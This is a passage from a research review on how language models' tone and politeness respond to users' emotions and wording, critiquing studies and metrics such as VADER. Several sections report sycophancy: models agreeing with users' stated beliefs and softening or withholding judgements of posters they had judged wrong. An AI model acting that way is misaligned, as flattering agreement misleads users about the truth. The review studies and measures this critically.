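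The sensitive-topic results also fit badly with Bardol's conclusion that tone effects disappear on such topics. Between positive and negative wording, the share of negative replies rises from 0% to 67%, and the share of positive ones falls from 40% to 0%. Bardol relies here on the Frobenius distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between two sets of proportions, and reports a distance between positive and negative wording of 0.53 on sensitive topics and 1.43 on everyday ones. But the rows above give

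√(0.67² + 0.27² + 0.40²) = 0.83

and the same calculation on the main table gives only 0.19, or 0.40 with the corrected row. On these figures the user's wording matters more on sensitive topics than on average.

### Agreement recorded as tone

Even if the figures were consistent, they would measure stance rather than tone, because the rating instructions are to judge whether the answer takes an "affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question". The warm reply about the hangover would count as negative, and the curt "Yes, obviously" as positive.

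In one of Bardol's examples, GPT-4 was asked in three ways whether AI can replace teachers, and all three times it said that AI could not. Bardol calls this "tone immunity", but a model with a settled answer ought to give the same one each time. A study of tone needs to measure whether the model gave that answer warmly to one user and stiffly to another, and the labels do not record this.

A related flaw is that the prompts change more than tone. Someone who calls a claim obvious and adds "isn't it?" is also expressing a belief and asking for agreement. When affirmative replies rise from 8 to 26, GPT-4 may be going along with the user's belief rather than responding to emotion, which would be sycophancy wherever the evidence didn't justify a yes.

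It is unclear what "positive" means for replies to the negative prompts. If a user says that the benefits of coffee are dubious and asks GPT-4 to agree, an affirmative position could be "Yes, coffee helps", which contradicts the user, or "Yes, that is doubtful", which agrees. Bardol's rebound exists only if "positive" has the first meaning; otherwise, the replies counted as a rebound are further cases of agreement.

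GPT-4 rated its own replies, so any blind spots in its writing may also affect its ratings. The rating instructions came before the answer and could have influenced it. GPT-4's average confidence was 0.88 for positive labels, 0.80 for neutral and 0.72 for negative. Bardol interprets this as reluctance to be negative, but a "no" with several qualifications is also harder to classify. GPT-4 answered each prompt only once, at a setting that makes word choice partly random, so it is unknown how often a label would have changed if it had answered the same prompt again.

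Despite these problems, the effect of positive leading wording still holds. It raised the share of replies labelled affirmative from 15.4% to 50.0%, and those two rows fit both versions of the totals. Treating the two sets of replies as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 51 percentage points for the increase, so it is too large to attribute to chance. The finding is about stance and covers only one model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4, which was readier to affirm a claim when the user had called it obvious.

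A better version of the experiment would keep the question's wording the same and put the emotion in a separate sentence that doesn't suggest an answer, as in "I'm having an awful morning. Does coffee improve concentration?" Independent raters would then score the tone of the reply. None of the studies described below uses this whole design, but each uses part of it.

### Joyful messages and angry ones

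Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, classified the emotion of replies directly. They sent short English messages, either Reddit comments or imitations of them, to two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, with no system prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had labelled each message as neutral or as one of six emotions, and it labelled the replies the same way.

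For each emotion, recall here is the share of messages that received a reply with the same emotion. Dividing it by precision is informative because the matches cancel out:

recall / precision = (matches / messages) / (matches / replies) = replies / messages

A ratio of 2 for joy means two joyful replies for every joyful message. The baseline is therefore the mix of emotions in the users' messages. The ratios below are calculated from Zhang and Zhong's recall and precision figures.

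| Emotion | Qwen3-4B: recall | Qwen3-4B: replies per message | Llama 3.2-3B: recall | Llama 3.2-3B: replies per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 81% | 2.2 | 58% | 1.5 |
| Neutral | 83% | 1.3 | 88% | 1.5 |
| Sadness | 56% | 1.1 | 49% | 1.0 |
| Anger | 18% | 0.3 | 16% | 0.3 |
| Disgust | 14% | 0.2 | 8% | 0.1 |

Both models responded to the user's emotion, but very unevenly. They usually gave joyful replies to joyful messages but rarely gave angry replies to angry ones. Nearly two thirds of Qwen's joyful replies were to messages not labelled joyful. These results are better evidence for something like a tone floor than anything in Bardol's table, but the pattern may not be peculiar to language models. Few people want an angry answer when they are angry, and the study has no human replies for comparison.

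Zhang and Zhong also tried one-line system prompts. An instruction to remain calm and composed changed little, which suggests that the models were already fairly calm. A prompt describing Qwen as very emotional did not bring its replies closer to users' emotions. Qwen wrote 6.5 times as many sad replies as there were sad messages, and the share of neutral messages that got a neutral reply fell from 83% to 21%.

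The paper's main weakness is its emotion labels. It presents the sample message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as sad, so a fitting cheerful reply counts as a mismatch. Enough such errors would make the excess of joy look larger than it is. Angry and joyful messages also tend to have different subjects, so some of the apparent reaction to tone may be a reaction to topic.

Models pick up a user's vocabulary too, which could mislead any instrument that counts words. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The measure is the probability that a reply contains a feature when the preceding message did, minus the overall probability that a reply contains it:

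convergence = P(feature in reply | feature in message) − P(feature in reply)

For a set of common nouns, the average was 0.442 for models replying to users and 0.141 for users replying to models. For negations such as "not" and "never", it was 0.213 and 0.081, and it was close to zero in two collections of conversations between people. So a user who writes in negatives tends to get negatives back. A word-list scorer could score the reply as colder even if a reader would notice no change in attitude. Models may learn this matching before post-training, since *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, generally matched the style of a conversation less than pretrained ones did.

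### A mood mentioned in advance

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) kept the user's message the same and varied a separate description of the user's mood. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first judged each post as the work of an unnamed third party. They then received the same post as a message from the user, either alone or after a system prompt describing the user as sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic.

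The main measure was stance, which Li and colleagues distinguished from politeness and empathy. GPT-4.1 labelled the replies, in substantial agreement with three human annotators. Of the posters a model had judged to be in the wrong, between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) were not judged so when the model was addressing them. The models with the largest shifts became harsher in at most a few percent of cases, and Claude never did.

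Mentioning a mood made the models more lenient still. Averaged over the seven models, it raised the share of withheld judgements by 12.9 percentage points for lonely users, 10.3 for distressed ones and 7.8 for joyful ones. On the opinion forum, models more often avoided taking any position. GPT-4o changed the most. Among posts it had disagreed with as a third party, the share of replies with no stance rose by 63.2 points for angry users. But it had disagreed with under a tenth of the posts, so this rise amounts to about two dozen replies.

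In a further analysis of the opinion forum, Li and colleagues measured wording. They compared each of the seven models under each of the seven moods with the same model when no mood was mentioned, for a total of 49 comparisons. Boosters are words that strengthen a claim, such as "definitely". Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, expressed in standard deviations.

| Feature of the reply | Significant increases, out of 49 | Largest Cohen's d | More common when the reply |
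|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges per sentence | 35 | 0.77 | disagrees or partly agrees |
| Strong emotional reaction | 49 | 0.60 | takes no stance |
| Boosters per sentence | 42 | 1.29 | agrees or takes no stance |

Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 49 tests, so the models clearly changed how they wrote. Their emotional reactions grew stronger for every mood, most of all for sadness, distress and anger. They also hedged more with sad, lonely and distressed users than with happy ones. Because the models answered unhappiness with sympathy and caution, measuring only whether they mirrored the user's mood would have missed much of their reaction.

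It is harder to tell how much of this is tone, because stance changed at the same time. Models hedge more when they disagree and show more emotion when they take no stance. If mentioning a mood moves replies from partial agreement to no stance, the average amount of sympathy will rise even if the tone of each kind of reply stays the same. However, Li and colleagues read the replies and report that those with an unchanged stance also seemed more empathetic and less direct. The result for boosters is less reliable, because replies with no stance are among the highest in their detailed findings but among the lowest in their summary.

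The comparison also lacks a control where the system prompt gives personal information unrelated to mood, such as that the user has been busy lately. Such information might make replies more personal too. And because the mood is stated outright and the post never changes, the experiment tests how the model responds to a feeling it has been told about, which is related to how it responds to tone but not the same.

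### Joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, added emotional sentences to requests for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems. They wrote 17 such additions themselves, expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write 415 more at intensities from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini then answered each request with and without the addition and judged which of its two answers was more positive. A score of 0.5 means that the addition made no difference, and a higher score means that it made the answer more positive. Averaged over the three kinds of work, the scores were:

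| Emotion in the addition | Written by people | Written by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Encouragement | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Insecurity | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions increase sycophancy and that negative ones have minuscule effects. The scores don't support either claim very well. Encouragement written by people made answers slightly less positive on average, about as much as anger did, and insecurity had the largest effect. A more positive answer is also not necessarily sycophantic, since the poem may deserve the praise. The score is more useful as a measure of tone than of sycophancy, though it doesn't separate a friendlier manner from a more favourable verdict on the work.

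The effect of insecurity may come from content. One of the additions written by people expresses doubt that the model can solve the problem, and a model that takes this as information might well give a more guarded answer. The gap between the two columns is another reason for caution. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the additions, answered them and compared the answers, so it may have reacted to phrases typical of its own writing. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and the absence of significance tests. They also report results only by emotion, so the scores do not show whether stronger feeling has a stronger effect, which a search for a tone floor would need to establish.

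Feeling is also hard to separate from content in praise and criticism. Skierkowska, Kurowski and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Effects of Emotionally Valenced Feedback Prompts on LLM Response Style*, asked three models everyday questions in Polish and compared their replies before and after a line of feedback. The positive feedback contained only praise, while the negative feedback combined criticism with instructions such as "Check the facts before answering!" After praise, replies became 39 words shorter for GPT-4o mini, 52 words shorter for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 24 words longer for Mistral Small. After criticism, they became 29 words shorter, 18 words shorter and 42 words longer, respectively.

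Each model's replies thus changed in the same direction whether the user was pleased or displeased. This suggests that the change came mainly from the extra turn in the conversation rather than its emotional tone. A neutral follow-up such as "Please answer again" would have tested this, but the pilot study did not include one. Length is also a poor measure of tone, since a short reply can be warm.

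### Frustrated users of voice assistants

The most carefully controlled of these experiments found no detectable change in style. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested eight models that take speech directly as input, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 353 tasks in knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction following. A language model rewrote each task to sound frustrated and impatient while keeping every fact and requirement, and reviewers checked the rewrites. A speech synthesiser then read each version in both a neutral and a frustrated voice, producing four recordings per task with the same content and speaker.

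Luo and colleagues measured style on 89 tasks with free-form answers by counting the words in each reply and the share of replies with at least one conciliatory marker, such as "sorry", "I understand" or "happy to help". When both wording and voice were neutral, between 1.1% and 7.9% of replies contained a marker, depending on the model. Frustrated wording changed that share by between −1.2 and +5.8 percentage points and the average length by between −15 and +17 words. All the 95% confidence intervals for these changes included zero, as did those for a frustrated voice.

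Unusually, Luo and colleagues also tested whether the models had detected the frustration. In a separate request, they asked each model to label the speaker's voice as neutral or frustrated. With neutral wording, the models labelled at most 3.1% of the frustrated-voice recordings as frustrated, although human listeners told the two voices apart 65.3% of the time. Because the models may have missed the cue, an unchanged reply to a frustrated voice is weak evidence of steadiness. With frustrated wording, the models labelled 40% to 75% of the recordings as frustrated, even when the voice was neutral, yet their replies still showed no clear change in style.

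With only 89 tasks, the comparison could have missed modest changes. For Qwen2.5-Omni, an older open model, the estimated rise in conciliatory replies was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 11.6. For ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, the upper end of the interval was a rise of 9 points. The word list is also crude. It would miss a gentler explanation that used none of the listed phrases, and it would count "calm" in a story the user had asked for.

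The tasks probably explain part of the contrast with the strong reactions that Li and colleagues found. Their users told personal stories or aired opinions, which naturally invite a sympathetic remark. The frustrated speakers made requests where sympathy is less natural, such as one for a café file in four sections with prescribed headings. A model's tone responsiveness on one kind of request may therefore be a poor guide to its responsiveness on another, just as tone skew varies with genre.

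The rewrites contained no insults or threats, and harsher wording might have had more effect. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) tested threats on coding models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5, and found that threats made the models 52.9% more defensive. Sycophancy rose with both sarcastic prompts (by 82.5%) and polite ones (by 36.4%). These are relative increases, so a large percentage can describe a small change from a low starting level.

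## Politeness when no aim is given, compared with people

Most experiments so far compared a model's replies with other replies from the same model. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared models with people in an awkward everyday situation, where someone asks for an opinion on a performance that may have been bad. The clearest difference was that models were more cautious than people, even when praising an excellent performance.

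### Two kinds of politeness and their markers

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based their theory of politeness on "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. A speaker with something unwelcome to say can respond to these wishes in four ways, illustrated here with replies that Zhao and Hawkins collected:

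- say it plainly, or "bald on record" ("It was terrible")
- add positive politeness, which attends to the wish for approval ("I can see you put in lots of effort")
- add negative politeness, which leaves the listener room to decide ("Maybe try adding some different flavoring ingredients next time?")
- go "off record" with a hint that the speaker could later deny ("It was interesting", of a performance the speaker disliked)

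Hedging belongs to negative politeness because "maybe" makes a suggestion easier to refuse.

To count such strategies, researchers need markers that a program or an annotator can recognise. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected requests from Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five raters judged each of about 11,000 requests on a slider from very impolite to very polite. After standardisation the average request scored 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. These are the average scores of Wikipedia requests that contain a given marker:

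| Marker | Kind of politeness | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude ("I really appreciate…") | positive | 0.87 |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | negative | 0.49 |
| "Could you" or "would you" | negative | 0.47 |
| Apology ("Sorry to bother you") | negative | 0.36 |
| Hedge ("I suggest we start with…") | negative | 0.14 |
| "Please" at the start | negative | −0.30 |

The same word can make a request more or less polite, depending on its position. Hedges barely raise the politeness score, with 28% of hedged requests in the most polite quarter, compared with 25% of a random sample. A reply full of hedges therefore has a lot of negative politeness, as the theory defines it, but readers may not find it especially polite. The scores also come from raters in the United States judging requests. Feedback on a performance threatens the wish for approval more than the wish to be left alone, so the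 same markers may work differently in feedback.

### Inferring an aim from the default answers

Zhao and Hawkins took their scenarios from a 2020 experiment by Yoon and colleagues. In one, Bob has just given a presentation and asks John, who knows a lot about presentations, how it was. The prompt gives John's true opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and his aim, which is to be informative, kind, or both. The model then picks what John would be most likely to say from eight options, which combine "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

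Besides these three aims, Zhao and Hawkins tested a default condition that states no aim. Combining 13 kinds of performance, four ratings and four conditions gave 208 scenarios, and each model answered every one 30 times. If a model's default answers resemble its answers under one of the stated aims, the model is behaving as if it had that aim.

An invented example shows how they measured resemblance. Suppose that a model judging a poor performance chooses among four of the options with these frequencies:

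| Option | No aim | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| "It wasn't good" | 35% | 6% | 70% |
| "It was terrible" | 25% | 4% | 0% |
| "It was good" | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the frequencies. When none of them are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of options and d is the difference between an option's ranks in the two columns. The "no aim" and "informative" columns have the same order, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1. Between "no aim" and "both", each option moves by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. This model's implicit aim would be to inform.

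Pearson's correlation, which takes account of the size of the frequencies, gives 0.61 for "informative" and 0.45 for "both". The informative column is still ahead, but the match is far from perfect, because the model with no aim spreads its choices much more widely. Zhao and Hawkins base their conclusions on Spearman's correlation and give Pearson's in an appendix. Here are both for the default answers of five large models:

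| Model | Spearman: informative | Spearman: both | Spearman: kind | Pearson: informative | Pearson: both | Pearson: kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
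| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

By Spearman's correlation, GPT-4o's default answers are almost identical to its "informative" answers, and Llama 3.3's are closest to its "both" answers. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that such differences reflect how developers trained the models. But by Pearson's correlation, GPT-4o's default answers are nearly as close to "both" as to "informative", and Llama 3.3's are closest to "informative". The models usually picked the same option repeatedly, which leaves many frequencies at or near zero, so Spearman's correlation depends heavily on the order of options that the model almost never chose.

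The low scores for kindness are more robust. On both measures, all five models' default answers correlate least with the kind aim, and by Spearman's measure none of the eleven models in the study had default answers closest to that aim. If models were cheerful regardless of the facts, their default answers should have resembled the ones they gave when the aim was to make Bob feel good.

The method compares each model only with itself, so it can miss differences between models and people. A model that softened its feedback even when asked to inform could have a default that counts as fully "informative" and still be gentler than people. Zhao and Hawkins saw some of this softening. When asked to inform someone about a poor performance, models sometimes used softened wording where people said "was bad". Yoon and colleagues had no default condition, so the multiple-choice task has no human answers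 to compare with the models' defaults.

### Post-training did not simply add kindness

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is the base model after post-training, so the two versions allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The Spearman correlation between the model's default and the "informative" aim rose from 0.58 to 0.75, while the correlation with the kind aim slipped from 0.57 to 0.53 and the one with "both" fell from 0.86 to 0.74. If post-training had simply made the model kinder, its default should have moved towards the kind aim.

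The rise is smaller, from 0.73 to 0.79, when the prompts describe the speaker's background. Other models do not follow the same pattern. In Qwen2.5 72B, the default was closer to "both" than to "informative" by the same 0.08 before and after post-training. Post-training also changes a model's answers under the stated aims, so a shift in correlation could come from those answers and not from the default. The comparison is good evidence against a uniform push towards kindness, but it can't measure how much any one model's tone changed.

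Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, addressed the self-comparison problem by fitting one mathematical model of polite speech to both people and language models. It assumes that a speaker gives each possible remark a score:

U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U_inf is high if the listener could work out the speaker's true opinion from the remark, and U_soc is high if the remark would lead the listener to infer a good rating. U_pre is high if the remark makes the speaker appear to have the desired balance of honesty and kindness. That balance is a number, φ, between 0 (entirely kind) and 1 (entirely informative). The speaker usually picks a high-scoring remark, so researchers can estimate φ and the three weights (the ωs) from a record of many choices.

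For the people in the 2020 experiment, φ was 0.49 when they aimed to inform, 0.37 when they aimed to be kind and 0.36 when they aimed for both. Murthy and colleagues describe the models' default as highly informational, and more so in versions that reason before answering. Low reasoning raised φ by 0.23 and medium reasoning by 0.21. However, for Google and OpenAI the reasoning and non-reasoning versions were different models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and GPT-4o), so reasoning may not be the only cause. Stated aims moved φ much further in models than in people. A model told to be kind may therefore exaggerate, which is a reason not to infer its default tone from its replies to prompts that specify a tone.

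Murthy and colleagues also took small Qwen and Llama models that were already post-trained and trained them further on preference data. The choice of starting model affected the final weights more than the choice of data did. A difference in politeness between two assistants could therefore exist before the training on feedback that people often blame for it.

### Feedback in the speaker's own words

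In their second experiment, Zhao and Hawkins replaced the eight fixed options, which left no room for compliments or words like "perhaps", with free-text replies. They recruited 156 people in the United States and Britain, who wrote 624 replies, including some for the default condition. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote another 624, with instructions to be as short as possible. A separate group of 156 people then compared human and model replies to the same scenario without being told to favour either kind.

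These evaluators preferred the model's reply in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest for the informative aim, at about 72%, and weakest when the scenario stated no aim, at about 58%. If a quarter of the 624 comparisons had no stated aim, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is roughly 51% to 66%. The models' advantage is therefore least certain in the condition closest to a neutral prompt.

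The models' feedback reflected the quality of the performance at least as clearly as people's did, rather than being uniformly pleasant. When evaluators chose between a model's reply for the correct rating and the same model's reply for a different rating, they picked the correct one 76% of the time, compared with 71% for human replies.

Zhao and Hawkins then labelled the politeness strategies in every reply. Both people and models used more positive politeness as the ratings rose. People also used less negative politeness when they had good news, but models kept using it. The gap was especially noticeable for performances worth two or three hearts when the aim was to inform.

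To express how far two sets of replies differ in their mix of strategies, the study uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and grows as they diverge:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| People and models | 0.023 |
| No aim and informative | 0.020 |
| No aim and both | 0.033 |
| No aim and kind | 0.131 |
| Informative and kind | 0.180 |
| 0 hearts and 3 hearts | 0.286 |

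Randomly shuffling the labels "person" and "model" gives a divergence of only 0.006, so the difference between people and models is real. It is small, less than a tenth of the difference between feedback on the worst and best performances, though an average over all ratings will understate a gap concentrated at the top. The comparisons between aims seem to pool people and models, and they again place the default near "informative" and far from "kind". Since half of the writers were people, people too may ordinarily treat an unexplained request for feedback as a request for information.

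### Hedged praise

Negative politeness in praise is interesting because the speaker has little reason for it. The scenario fixes the speaker's opinion, so real uncertainty can't justify a hedge. Li and colleagues found that models hedge more when they disagree, but models have nothing to disagree with in a three-heart rating.

Take two invented replies to Bob after a three-heart presentation:

- "That was brilliant, Bob! I loved every minute."
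- "I think this was perhaps one of the stronger presentations I've seen, and it might work well for a larger audience."

Both are favourable. The first builds rapport and has no hedges, while the second has three ("I think", "perhaps" and "might") and little warmth. If people tend to write the first and a model tends to write the second, the model uses too much negative politeness but is not too positive. It may even be less positive than people, since Bob could take "perhaps one of the stronger" as a two-heart opinion. A reply can also be far too positive with no negative politeness, as in "Wow, you're a star!" after a zero-heart presentation.

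"Too polite" and "too positive" are therefore separate findings and need different remedies. Training a model to sound less enthusiastic would not remove the hedges from the second reply and might make it colder.

Zhao and Hawkins warn that listeners may interpret hedged praise as criticism, but they did not test this. Their evaluators' choices give little sign that hedging makes replies unappealing, since the mix of strategies hardly differed between preferred and rejected replies (a divergence of 0.008, which could be chance). Zhao and Hawkins guess that evaluators overlooked the stated ratings and aims and picked whatever sounded nicer. Such a preference for positive tone would also matter when people vote on chatbot replies.

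### Weak points in the comparison

The models in this study predicted what a character called John, whom the prompt describes as knowledgeable, would say, rather than giving feedback to a user. GPT-4o may predict that an expert would be frank but still be gentle when a real user shares a poem. Murthy and colleagues also tested two other versions of the prompt, one addressing the model as the speaker and one as an assistant, but their main results average over all three.

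The labelling is a more serious concern. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the politeness markers, and the researchers checked every label and corrected those they thought wrong. The mix of strategies in GPT-4.1's labels differed from the corrected mix by 0.073, about three times the difference between people and models. Claude's differed by 0.026, still slightly more than the difference between people and models. The main finding therefore depends on the corrections, which Zhao and Hawkins call just one way of assigning the labels.

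Some of the categories are also debatable. Zhao and Hawkins follow Brown and Levinson in treating deference as negative politeness, whereas Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues treat it as positive. One of the replies labelled deferential reads "In my expert opinion, your painting is fabulous", which sounds more confident than cautious. Because the study reports the excess for negative politeness as a whole, it is unclear how much of the excess is hedging.

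The three models that wrote free-text replies all date from 2024. Zhao's (2026) master's thesis, *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, is based on the same study and uses the same models, so it cannot show whether newer models still hedge their praise.

### Requests for advice, and Persian etiquette

In a larger study, *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found much more hedging and warmth in models than in people. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3,027 personal questions that already had human answers. GPT-4o labelled each reply for several behaviours, and its labels matched the majority view of three annotators at least 83% of the time. On average, 87% of model replies used indirect language (negative politeness), compared with 20% of human replies, and 76% offered emotional validation (positive politeness), compared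 with 22%.

Cheng and colleagues count both behaviours as "social sycophancy", but neither requires the model to sacrifice accuracy. The figures are better evidence about tone, but they have limitations. Many of the questions describe loneliness or a failing relationship, so they are not neutral prompts even though they state no aim. Some human answers were very blunt, such as "End it. You can't fix this for him", and almost any assistant would look gentle by comparison. Each label records only whether a behaviour occurs in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to include it. Zhao and Hawkins reduced this last problem by asking their models to be brief, which may partly explain why they found a smaller difference.

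Removing all the warmth and hedging would not necessarily improve the replies either. *FIGS* (2026) tested the scoring method of Cheng and colleagues on replies from a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Replies written to be as cold and direct as possible passed as free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate test of whether the amount of validation suited the situation. The model was instructed to write this way, so these replies don't show how polite it is by default.

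The difference between models and people can reverse in another language. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, studied taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often refuse an offer before accepting it. If a taxi driver in Iran says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying, so a model that accepts with warm thanks is rude despite its friendly tone.

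The study tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, on 450 scenarios set in Iran. Where custom called for taarof, the models responded appropriately in 34% to 42% of cases, compared with 82% for native Persian speakers and 42% for people with no Iranian background. Where custom favoured directness, the models responded appropriately in 76% to 93% of cases. By Persian speakers' standards, then, the models were too direct. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models trained mostly on English as tending towards English-speaking norms of directness.

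A standard English-based politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations, so the classifier alone would have missed the problem. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's success rate where taarof was expected rose from 37% to 69%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. These models could evidently follow Persian manners better than their English replies suggested, so default politeness measured in one language may not hold for the same model in another.

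## Model conversations compared with human conversations

Casual conversation may be a better place to look for a default tone than requests for feedback or personal advice, which give the other person more reason to be tactful. For *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models hold thousands of group chats. Seven models scored as more positive than people in both human comparison datasets, and the eighth did so in one. Studies with other human texts or scoring methods found smaller differences, and some found model text more neutral.

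### Chatrooms full of models

The models were GPT-4o, o3 and an older GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, three of Meta's Llama models and two from DeepSeek. In each chat, two or more copies of one model took turns playing different characters. Half of the chats used characters invented by the model, such as a 34-year-old marketing coordinator, and the other half used short personas written by people. The topics were the model's own suggestions, random keywords such as "Telephone, Google, Human", or debate questions, for example on government surveillance. The prompt specified two or three sentences per turn, or silence if a character had nothing new to add, but did not specify a tone.

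Bian and colleagues compared about 179,000 messages from these chats with about 320,000 from two collections of human conversations, PersonaChat and TopicalChat. They scored every message with VADER, the word list with added rules for negation and emphasis. The models' average score was higher (p < 0.0001).

The p-value is good evidence that the average scores differ, but not that a reader would notice the difference. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, a gap of only 0.005 on VADER's scale from −1 to 1 would be enough to produce that p-value in samples this large. The calculation also treats messages as independent, although messages in the same chat influence each other.

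The exception was o3, which did not differ significantly from the people in TopicalChat (p = 0.971). A p-value that close to 1 means the two averages were almost the same. But o3 was significantly more positive than the people in PersonaChat, which implies that the people in TopicalChat were more positive than those in PersonaChat. The size of o3's positive skew therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

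The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the other six. Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning before answering makes a model's behavior more realistic. But reasoning may not be the only difference between the two groups of models, as in Murthy and colleagues' comparison.

### How VADER scores a polite sentence

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed the VADER tool for social media. Ten people rated each of about 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The final list contains about 7,500 of these, each with its average rating, or valence. "Okay" has a valence of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Words not on the list count as 0.

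The program then adjusts the valences for context. In the version published by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the main rules are:

- "very" or a similar word just before an emotional word strengthens it by 0.293
- capital letters strengthen a word by 0.733 if the rest of the text is not all in capitals
- each exclamation mark, up to four, strengthens the total by 0.292
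- a negation among the three preceding words multiplies the valence by −0.74
- "but" halves the valences before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5

The program adds up the adjusted valences to get a total, s, and converts it to a score between −1 and 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

Suppose a company writes to a job applicant, "It was great to meet you, but the job has gone to someone else." The only emotional word is "great". Because it comes before "but", its valence falls from 3.1 to 1.55, and the score is

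1.55 / √(1.55² + 15) = 0.37

Hutto and Gilbert count any score above 0.05 as positive, so this rejection is clearly positive. If the company splits the rejection into two sentences and drops the "but", the score rises to 0.62. If the company leaves out the polite wording and writes only "The job has gone to someone else", the score is 0.

As with the hangover reply, the tone is warm although the news is bad, so the score is not evidence of optimism or agreement. A chat full of polite refusals could score just as high. Bian and colleagues nevertheless conclude from higher scores that models express "more agreement, praise, and optimism".

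VADER also misjudges some kinds of polite wording. "I don't think it was good" scores 0.44, the same as "It was good", because "don't" is four words before "good" and the program checks only the preceding three. Hutto and Gilbert found that checking three words catches nearly 90% of negations, but in softened criticism the negation is often further away. VADER can also score sympathy as negative. "That sounds horrible" is a kind reply to someone who has had a bad day, but it scores −0.54.

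The formula also gives longer messages more extreme scores. A message with one "good" scores 0.44, and a message three times as long with three of them scores 0.83, although its wording is no warmer. The models were told to write two or three sentences. If the people typed shorter messages, some of the gap between their scores and the models' is due to length.

### More positive, with fewer emotion words

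Bian and colleagues also used LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that calculates what share of a text's words belong to categories such as emotion, negation and social life. LIWC ignores how strong a word is. Hutto and Gilbert point out that it gives "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score, since each contains one positive word.

Models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. Models also used more words about thinking, such as "know" and "because", and more about achievement, power and reward. People used more social words, informal language and emotion words. A study in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey similarly found that model-written conversations were more abstract and showed less personal involvement than human ones.

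It may seem odd that people used more emotion words but had lower sentiment scores. The explanation is that LIWC's emotion category counts positive and negative words together, while VADER subtracts the negative from the positive. Here are two invented messages:

| Message | Emotion words | Share of all words | VADER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 10 words | one "great", one "horrible" | 20% | 0.15 |
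| Model, 40 words | three "good" | 7.5% | 0.83 |

The person's message is more emotional, but its positive and negative words nearly cancel out, while the model's few emotion words are all positive. Fewer negations would raise the model's score further, because VADER reverses the valence of a positive word that follows a negation.

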